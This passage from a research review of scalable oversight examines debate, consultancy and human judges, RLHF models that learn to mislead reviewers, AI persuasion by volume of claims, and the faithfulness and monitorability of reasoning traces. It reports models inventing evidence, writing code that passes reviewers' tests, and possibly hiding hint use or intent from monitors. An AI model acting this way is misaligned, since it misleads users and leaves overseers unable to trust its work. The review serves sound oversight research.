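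Judges' accuracy rose from 63.2% to 70.1% over 448 debates and fell from 61.4% to 60.0% over 448 consultancies. Debate raised accuracy by about 7 points in both groups. The paper's larger figure, 15.2 points for people with mainstream views, is the gap between their accuracy after debate and after consultancy. About half of that gap arose because consultancy lowered their accuracy.

In the consultancies, where judges heard only one side of a case, correct arguments persuaded them more often than wrong ones, but wrong ones still often succeeded. When the consultant was right and the judge had started out wrong, the judge switched to the correct answer 75% of the time. When the consultant was wrong and the judge had started out right, the judge gave up the correct answer 51% of the time.

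After consultancy, people's confidence estimates had a Brier score (mean squared error) of 0.335, worse than the 0.25 they would have scored by always guessing 50%. After debates, the score was 0.231, only slightly better than always guessing 50%. Debate made people less likely to be confidently wrong, but their confidence was still a poor guide to whether they were right.

### Believing a model that is usually right

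A consultant that argues for the wrong answer half the time is a useful worst case, but people are more likely to use a model that is usually right. A method for judging that model's answers has to help them do better than they would by accepting every answer.

In *Confirmation Bias*, Recchia, Mangat and colleagues (2026) found that this is difficult. Over several weeks, 106 freelancers worked through 48 questions about contract law, evidence law, surgery and Lojban, a constructed language. For each question, they read GPT-4's answer and explanation, knowing that its answers were "correct most of the time, but not all of the time". They then spent about 20 minutes researching the question online. Half also received a list of questions that GPT-4 had written to help them test its answer.

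The participants with the list were right 73% of the time, those without it 74%, and GPT-4 alone 75%. On average, participants who did research were no more accurate than if they had copied GPT-4's answers. Their research also made them more confident in those answers, including the wrong ones. Their confidence rose less for wrong answers than for right ones, so they had some ability to detect errors.

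Participants' notes suggest that this happened partly because many of them took the absence of a contradiction as confirmation. One participant decided that some evidence was admissible in court because it met several exceptions to the hearsay rule, and "saw no reasoning" that favoured the other option. The questions GPT-4 suggested were also a poor guide. On problems it had got wrong, experts thought only 39% of them were likely to lead a layperson towards the right answer.

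This matters for legibility because readers had the explanations available. A layperson can follow every sentence of an argument about hearsay without knowing that it omits the rule that decides the case. Clear writing and sentence-by-sentence checking won't reveal the omission, so the reader needs someone to mention the missing rule.

An opponent is meant to do that, but the group's test of debate was limited. In a pilot study, 192 people answered questions while chatting with GPT-3.5 Turbo, and half of them also saw a one-turn debate over the two possible answers. People were right 73% of the time with the debate and 69% without it, while the model alone was right 75% of the time. Those who saw the debate could still ask the model what it thought and defer to it.

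Recchia and colleagues suspect that deference also explains an earlier success, the 2022 finding by Bowman and colleagues that people working with a model outperformed both the model and people working alone. A person could achieve this by answering whatever they knew and copying the model on everything else, a strategy that turns into pure copying as models improve. When Recchia and colleagues went back to the transcripts, they found that people did best on the factual questions when they hadn't talked to the model at all, and worse the longer they talked. There was no such pattern for the QuALITY stories, where few people could have known the answers beforehand.

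Recchia and colleagues knew of no public experiment with human judges and a leading model as the consultant in which any method had beaten open consultancy, where the model argues for the answer it believes. The two studies of prior beliefs aren't counterexamples, since both assigned the consultant a side. However, Recchia and colleagues didn't test multi-turn debate, and they say their results don't show how well stronger methods would work. Recchia also contributed to a study of debate itself, *Investigating the limits of free-form debate as a scalable oversight strategy* (Tan, Tsyplenkov and colleagues, 2026).

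### Training for approval with no opponent

None of the debaters in these studies, whether people or models, had been trained to win. Training can produce tricks that prompting doesn't, as it did with model judges in the mathematics experiments. The closest evidence on human judges comes from training without an opponent.

In *Language Models Learn to Mislead Humans via RLHF* (2024), Wen and colleagues trained models on QuALITY questions and programming problems using reinforcement learning from human feedback (RLHF), the standard method of rewarding a model for answers that people are likely to approve of. They then gave people 3 to 10 minutes to decide whether each output was correct, and compared the verdicts with an answer key. Unlike OpenAI's sneaky prover, whose solutions also became more convincing to people, these models had not been instructed to deceive.

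After training, people approved a larger share of the model's outputs, but the outputs were no more likely to be correct. The share of wrong answers that people accepted rose by 24.1 percentage points on the stories and 18.3 points on the programs. As in DeepMind's baseline, a developer who saw only the rising approval would have thought the model was improving.

On the stories, the trained models picked out or invented evidence for wrong answers and made arguments that were consistent but untrue or contained subtle causal errors. Their programs had errors that the reviewers' own tests didn't catch, and fewer of the common mistakes that reviewers look for.

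The programs also became less readable. The theoretical case for debate assumes that a judge will be less willing to accept work it can't follow, but these reviewers evidently didn't penalize obscure code enough to stop it from becoming more common. This doesn't show that they preferred obscure code, because the same programs also passed their tests, and that may be what convinced them.

### Persuasion by quantity

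A persuasive text can be readable and still overwhelm its reader. Hackenburg, Wagner and colleagues (2026), in *AI out-persuades expert humans in text-based dialogue*, compared models with increasingly skilled people, including world debating champions. Each persuader chatted with a member of the public about a British policy question, and the researchers measured how much that person's agreement changed on a 100-point scale. Compared with a neutral chat, the models moved people by about 14 points and the elite debaters by 8.

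Much of the difference seems to come from how much the models wrote. Their replies averaged 294 words and arrived within a second, while the debaters took about 95 seconds to write 54 words. When the researchers held a model to roughly the debaters' length and speed, its advantage over debaters who had practised against it disappeared. The researchers changed length and speed together, so it's unclear which mattered more.

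Hackenburg and colleagues point to the number of factual claims as an explanation for persuasiveness. An unrestricted model made about 37 checkable claims per conversation, and a restricted one made about 12. Across the models and groups of people, the number of claims predicted persuasion better than the number of accurate claims did. But the number of claims can't be the whole explanation, because the coached debaters made only about 5 per conversation and were as persuasive as the restricted model.

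The models' tone doesn't explain their advantage. They used fewer intensifying words than the human persuaders did, although they also hedged less, so someone watching for bluster would have noticed little in these conversations. DeepMind's critic models did learn to write in capitals and bold text, but their judge was a model.

The most worrying result for legibility is that readers thought the unrestricted model argued better and taught them more than the restricted one, but were almost completely unable to sense when it was wrong. They rated it about 12 points higher on each scale. The share of a persuader's claims that were false had a correlation of only 0.05 with the reader's impression that the persuader had lied or made things up. Inaccurate claims were as strongly associated as accurate ones with readers feeling they had learned a lot.

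A researcher can't tell whether debate training makes reasoning clearer just by asking readers whether they found it clear. In OpenAI's timed test, people had to separate right solutions from wrong ones, which avoided this problem. The persuasion experiments had no right answers because they dealt with opinions on policy. They show that quantity can change people's opinions, but they don't measure how often it would lead people to accept a bad proof.

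### What an opponent could expose

Omitted evidence is among the easiest of these problems for an opponent to fix. If a model quotes three misleading lines from a story, an opponent with the same story can quote a line that corrects them. Invented quotations are even easier to deal with if a program checks them. Michael's judges made many of their errors in consultancy because they lacked evidence that the consultant had left out, and Wen's models also omitted evidence and invented quotations on the same kind of question.

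A program that passes the reviewer's tests but fails elsewhere is also a good target for the opponent, who can supply an input that makes the program give a wrong result without having to explain the code. The reviewer can then run the program on that input. This would catch the error but wouldn't make the code any more readable. Debate would discourage unreadable code only if the opponent could win votes by complaining about it, and Wen's reviewers don't seem to have minded it very much.

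An opponent could also make it harder to defer to the model. When two copies of the same model disagree, knowing that the model is usually right doesn't tell the reader which copy to believe. An opponent helps less when one side always proposes and the other always attacks. DeepMind's critic had almost stopped conceding by the end of training. A reader who notices that the critic objects to everything may ignore it and go back to trusting the proposer.

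A large number of claims is harder for an opponent to counter. Suppose an argument makes 37 factual claims, 7 of them false, and the opponent has 100 words, enough to refute 3 of the false ones. That leaves 34 unchallenged claims, 4 of them false. Some readers would distrust the whole argument after seeing three false claims, so making so many claims would backfire. Others would still give weight to the unchallenged claims. These experiments don't show which reaction is more common, because the persuaders in the policy conversations had no opponents.

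Debate rules can limit this tactic. Carro and colleagues limited both debaters to 100 words a turn, which leaves little room for many claims. DeepMind limited only the critic's words, but its task was mathematics, where one false step can invalidate a proof. Limiting only the critic would give the proposer more of an advantage on a question about policy or medicine, where an argument can hold even if several of its claims are refuted.

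Debate can correct some, but probably not all, of the false beliefs that a reader already holds. Rahman and colleagues found that sceptics improved about as much as other people did after debates, so an opponent can persuade someone who starts out hostile. But their debaters had sources that contained the answer. If both debaters share the reader's mistake, neither will find the flaw and point it out.

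A user who reads a debate-trained solution without its critique is in much the same position as Wen's reviewers, who read one text with nobody to object to it. Any difference would have to come from what the proposer learned in training. In DeepMind's game, the proposer writes its solution before the critic replies, so a habit of leaving out claims that a critic would attack should persist when the critic is gone. That habit would protect the reader only from the kinds of error that critics punished during training. The kinds that convinced a judge despite the critic would still appear in the text.

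## Reasoning traces: whether the visible argument shows how the answer was reached

A reader can correctly accept a clear solution without knowing how the model found the answer. In DeepMind's debate experiment, the judge never saw the private reasoning trace, so a proposer could find an answer by one method, or guess it, and then write up another method that the judge would accept more readily. Kim and Lee's translator could also present a different method from the solver's, since it only had to keep the solver's final answer. Most of the evidence on traces comes from models that had no debate training, so it shows what can go wrong with a trace but not how debate changes one.

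### Whether a checkable solution is enough

The case for ignoring the trace is that a proof's validity doesn't depend on how its author found it. Mathematicians leave their false starts out of published proofs, and readers don't trust the theorems less for it. The formal definition of checkability fits this view, because it covers only the solution, the correct answer and the verifier. Ignoring the trace also lets the model reason in whatever form works best, which may reduce the legibility tax.

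This argument depends on a verifier that can't be fooled, and none of the experiments had one. When Kenton and colleagues prompted the proposer to give wrong answers, it sometimes revealed this early in training with remarks such as "Wait, I was supposed to give a wrong answer". A judge who reads that doesn't need to find the mathematical error. A more careful proposer would leave such remarks in its private trace, where the judge couldn't see them.

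The case for reading the trace is strongest when a correct answer isn't the only concern. Emmons and colleagues want to detect dangerous plans, such as a model's decision to trick a user into granting it full control of a computer. Xiong, Chen and Lakkaraju (2026), in *Monitorability as a Free Gift*, point out that code can look benign and still serve a malicious purpose. How a model reaches its answer can also matter in harmless cases. In the earlier example, a model that pairs off the odd numbers from 1 to 99 can also add up those from 1 to 101 (2,601), while one that only remembers 2,500 may not be able to.

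Kirchner and colleagues acknowledge that checkability may not capture everything people want from legibility. If a reader can fully check a proof, the trace adds nothing to their confidence in the answer. The trace matters more when the reader can check only part of the work, or needs to know what the model was trying to do. Even then, it helps only if someone can understand it and it at least partly reflects how the model reached its answer.

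### Rating traces with a strong model

Emmons and colleagues argue that nobody can measure faithfulness directly, because nobody can perfectly interpret a model's internal computation as a process of reasoning. But they reason that if a task is too hard for the model to solve without writing out its steps, part of the computation has to happen in the trace. On an easy task, the model may compute the answer without the trace and then write the trace as a rationalization. They therefore rate only traces that led to correct answers on hard tasks.

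The rater is another model, which scores each trace for legibility and coverage. Coverage means whether the trace contains all the reasoning the user would have needed to reach the same output. To test the rater, Emmons and colleagues damaged some traces. Rewriting a trace in a made-up language lowered its legibility score, and deleting its most important step lowered its coverage score. On undamaged traces, five reasoning models averaged 97% to 99.9% of the maximum score for legibility and 95% to 99.4% for coverage.

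Scores this close to the maximum are of little use for comparing training methods, because they would hardly change if debate made traces slightly clearer. *Reasoning Models Sometimes Output Illegible Chains of Thought* (Jose, 2025) reports less readable traces. It also used a model as the rater, but had it look for meaningless text. Roytburg, Sridhar and Ippolito object in *Measuring Weak-to-Strong Legibility of Reasoning Models* that ratings by people or strong models may be weak evidence of whether a weaker model can use a trace.

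### Letting a weaker model continue the trace

Roytburg and colleagues measured this by giving a weak model the first few sentences of a strong model's trace and having it continue the reasoning and answer. They then repeated the test, adding three more sentences of the trace each time. The 84,396 traces came from 12 open reasoning models and covered competition mathematics, graduate-level science and logic puzzles from law school admission tests. The main weak models had 3.8 billion and 1 billion parameters. The measure uses only problems that all the strong models had solved.

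Let μ(*x*) be the share of correct answers that the weak models give after reading the first *x*% of a trace. First-order transfer utility is the average of μ(*x*) over a set *X* of evenly spaced points (2%, 4% and so on up to 100%):

FOTU = (1/|*X*|) × Σ μ(*x*), summed over every *x* in *X*.

Here is an example with invented numbers and only four points.

| Strong model | After 25% | After 50% | After 75% | After 100% | First-order transfer utility |
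|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| A | 30% | 50% | 70% | 90% | 60% |
| B | 20% | 20% | 30% | 90% | 40% |

A's and B's complete traces are equally useful to the weak model, but A's help it sooner. B might skip steps the weak model needs, then state the answer at the end.

A trace that opened with the bare answer could score 100% without explaining anything. Second-order transfer utility therefore measures how evenly the points where weak models first answer correctly are spread over the trace. It is 1 if they are spread perfectly evenly and 0 if they all fall at the same point. Assuming weak models keep a correct answer once they reach it, A scores about 0.99, B about 0.61, and the trace that opens with the answer 0. Roytburg and colleagues also recalculated the first-order measure using only the part of each trace before the correct answer appeared, and the ranking of the models stayed similar.

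Accuracy had a weak negative correlation with first-order transfer utility (−0.39). GPT-OSS-120B was the most accurate of the 12 models but ranked 11th for transfer. Emmons and colleagues' rater had given the same model 99.7% for legibility, so traces that a strong rater finds easy to follow can still be hard for a weak model to use. Kimi-K2-Thinking and DeepSeek-R1 were clear exceptions to the correlation. They were the next most accurate after the two GPT-OSS models and ranked first and third for transfer.

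Longer traces tended to transfer better (a correlation of 0.68). Gemma-3-12B's traces averaged 686 tokens (words or parts of words) and ranked seventh for transfer, while OpenReasoning-32B's averaged 5,716 and ranked second. Magistral-Small's traces were among the shortest and ranked last. This is good evidence against equating short reasoning with legible reasoning. The ranking remained fairly similar after Roytburg and colleagues adjusted for length, so the correlation doesn't mean that padding helps.

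Transfer utility uses only traces with correct answers, so it can't show whether a weak reader would reject a wrong trace. In a separate test, weak models judged whether traces were correct, including some in which Gemini 2.5 Pro had inserted an error. On mathematics, the weak judges did better on traces from models with higher transfer utility, mainly because more of the traces they flagged were really wrong. On the logic puzzles, they flagged fewer correct traces from these models but didn't catch significantly more errors. On the science questions, the relationship disappeared after adjusting for length, probably because the small judges lacked the facts they needed.

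The study had no human participants, and a correlation across models can't show that training for transfer utility would make reasoning easier to check. Existing reward models, which score outputs during training, don't seem to favor transfer utility. The correlation between their scores and the transfer utility of individual traces was between about −0.09 and 0.02. A debate judge's scores might be just as weakly related to it.

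### Correct answers from invalid traces

A trace can reach the right answer without validly deriving it. The synthetic problems that Puduppully and colleagues used come with a record of which quantities each step should use. In one problem, each salt marsh has 21 manatees, and each manatee has 18 ilea (parts of the gut) and 21 salivary glands. The number of organs per manatee is the number of ilea plus the number of glands. A trace that added the 21 manatees to the 18 ilea, instead of the 21 glands, would get the right total, but the step would make no sense.

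The models had 124 million parameters, and their training traces were all valid. On problems with 15 operations, the longest in training, only 0.5% of correct answers came with an invalid trace. The share rose to 7.5% at 20 operations and 31.6% at 23. About half of the invalid traces at 23 operations had no errors in form or arithmetic, so a reader could find the fault only by comparing the trace with the problem.

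These models wrote no solution separate from their traces, so the result applies as much to visible solutions as to private traces. A judge who ruled only on the final answer, as DeepMind's judge was supposed to, would have to accept all of these derivations. The failures also became more common as problems went beyond the training range, so good traces on familiar problems are weak evidence that traces on unfamiliar problems will be good.

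Puduppully and colleagues then trained other models on damaged traces. In one version, they scrambled the words of roughly the first 30% of sentences into a meaningless block. The resulting model wrote similar blocks and never produced a valid trace, but it solved 75% of the 15-operation problems, compared with 25% for a model trained to answer without a trace. So a trace can apparently help a model even when part of it is gibberish. The experiment didn't measure faithfulness, and a model that writes an invalid trace may still do useful reasoning internally.

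### Whether the answer depends on the trace

Yu and colleagues tested dependence by making a model answer before it had finished its trace. Let *p*ₖ be the probability the model gives to its eventual answer after the first *k* of the trace's *T* tokens, and *p*_T the probability after the whole trace. The causal importance of the reasoning is

CIR = (1/*T*) × Σ JS(*p*ₖ, *p*_T), summed from *k* = 1 to *T*.

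JS is the Jensen–Shannon divergence, which is 0 when the two probabilities are equal and grows as they move apart. A model that has memorized the answer 2,500 assigns it a high probability from the first word, so the causal importance of its reasoning is close to 0 even if it then writes out a perfect derivation.

During RLVR, causal importance fell on 19 of the 40 kinds of puzzle, and it ended below 0.1 on 18. Yu and colleagues also trained models to answer directly. On tasks where causal importance and sufficiency (whether the reasoning alone points to an answer) both ended low, these models did about as well as those that reasoned first, so the traces probably contributed little.

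Adding causal importance to the reward increased causal importance without reducing accuracy, and generally made the reasoning more sufficient. Training on a small number of explanations from a stronger model before RLVR also improved both measures. On eight tasks where both had been close to zero, training on 64 explanations raised causal importance to about 0.4. Reasoning can therefore be both checkable and causally important, but neither property guarantees the other. The scrambled traces suggest that a model might depend heavily on text that nobody else can interpret.

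### How an unrewarded trace changes in training

Debate with a private trace resembles ordinary RLVR in that the reward depends on the outcome and, apart from format, not on what the trace contains. Xiong and colleagues studied how RLVR affects monitorability, roughly how well a monitor can tell from the trace what influenced the answer, mostly by adding hints to questions. They calculated a score by multiplying the share of real cases the monitor detects by the share of other cases it correctly clears. A monitor that detects 80% of real cases and clears 90% of the others scores 0.72, while one that flags everything scores 0.

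Earlier work had described better monitorability as a "free gift" of the first stages of RLVR. Xiong and colleagues found that the improvement depends on the training data. They trained two models, with 1.5 billion and 4 billion parameters, on different mixtures of tasks. In the first 300 steps, the monitorability score rose by as much as 0.17 with instruction-following data, but by only 0.06 with science questions. Training on mathematics raised it by 0.11 at first, then lowered it slightly. Better performance did not reliably go with better monitorability, and in some areas the two were negatively correlated.

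The smaller model's average score was 0.21 after training on hard problems, compared with 0.39 after training on easy ones. Raising the limit on its reasoning length from 4,096 to 8,192 tokens also lowered the average, from 0.36 to 0.29. This is compatible with the finding that longer traces transfer better, because a weak model needs the steps spelled out, while a monitor looking for the influence of a hint may have trouble finding it in a long and repetitive trace.

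The models were also less monitorable on harder problems, which seems to conflict with Emmons and colleagues' argument that hard tasks force a model to write out its reasoning. Xiong and colleagues suggest that when a model can't reliably solve a problem, it may use the hint without clearly saying so. The hint then makes the reasoning unnecessary. A similar problem could arise in debate if a proposer found a shortcut to the judge's approval.

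These results suggest that a debate-trained model's trace could become more or less informative for reasons unrelated to the opponent, such as the choice of problems. Showing the judge the trace is a risky remedy, because rewarding a model for traces that pass a monitor can teach it to hide what the monitor is meant to detect.

### Whether the judge found the real flaw

Even for the visible solution, a correct verdict doesn't show that the judge understood the argument. A judge who rejects solution (c) for the odd numbers because a critic called it incomplete is right, but might reject solution (a) for the same reason. *FindTheFlaws* (Recchia, Mangat et al., 2026) argues that studies of oversight should test whether judges who reject a flawed solution have identified what is wrong with it. Judges who haven't may be relying on rules of thumb that stop working on harder problems.

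Researchers assembled solutions in medicine, mathematics, science, programming, law, surgery and the constructed language Lojban, with expert notes on the errors. Models first decided whether a solution was correct and then described any error. On graduate-level science questions, GPT-4o was about as good as Claude Opus 4 and o3-mini at telling correct solutions from flawed ones, but worse at identifying the errors.

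The hardest arguments reached the right verdict about a computer program for the wrong reasons. The best model correctly explained what was wrong with only 40% of them, compared with 77% on the main set of flawed arguments about programs. Human experts managed 26%, which suggests that some of the errors were ambiguous. A model graded the explanations, so these figures depend partly on how it compared them. Still, Recchia and colleagues think faulty reasoning is harder to detect when the conclusion is right.

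Debate can produce this kind of argument, as the miscalculated counterexample in Arcadia Alignment's experiment shows. In Elasky and colleagues' tests, most of debate's benefit came from the critic's opening stance. Annotating errors would help show whether judges used the critic's reasons or only its verdict. It would also show whether a fall in accuracy on harder questions comes from judges failing to follow good arguments or from debaters winning more often with bad ones.

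### What a debate-training run would need to report

Kenton and colleagues' main measures are accuracy, reward and the judge's agreement with an answer key. To show whether debate training makes reasoning more legible, a developer would also need to report the following:

1. How often readers accept correct solutions, and how often they accept incorrect ones, when they see no critique. If these rates rise from 80% to 90% and from 30% to 40%, the solutions have become more convincing but no easier to judge. The readers should include people with a time limit and weak models from other families, and the test should cover several stages of training.

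2. The same two rates for solutions from a proposer trained to deceive. Readers may notice ordinary mistakes but miss errors that training has selected for being hard to spot.

3. A comparison with RLAIF and RLVR models of similar accuracy on the same problems. Without this, better mathematics could look like clearer writing. At least one run should leave out the instruction to be legible, so that any improvement can't come from the prompt.

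4. Separate results for problems that the judge can and can't solve alone, because the incentive to write clearly should be stronger on the ones it can't solve.

5. Whether readers who reject a solution can identify its error. One group should see only the solution, another the critic's verdict, and a third the full critique. Comparing the groups would show how much comes from the solution's clarity, from trust in the critic and from the critic's reasons.

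6. The transfer utility of the visible solutions, together with their length. This would show whether weaker models can use the intermediate steps, and whether any improvement comes with much longer text.

7. The causal importance and monitorability of the private traces before and after training, and how often the visible solution uses the same method as the trace. The developer should measure these without adding them to the reward. A solution could do well on every other test while the trace shows that the model found its answer in a different way.
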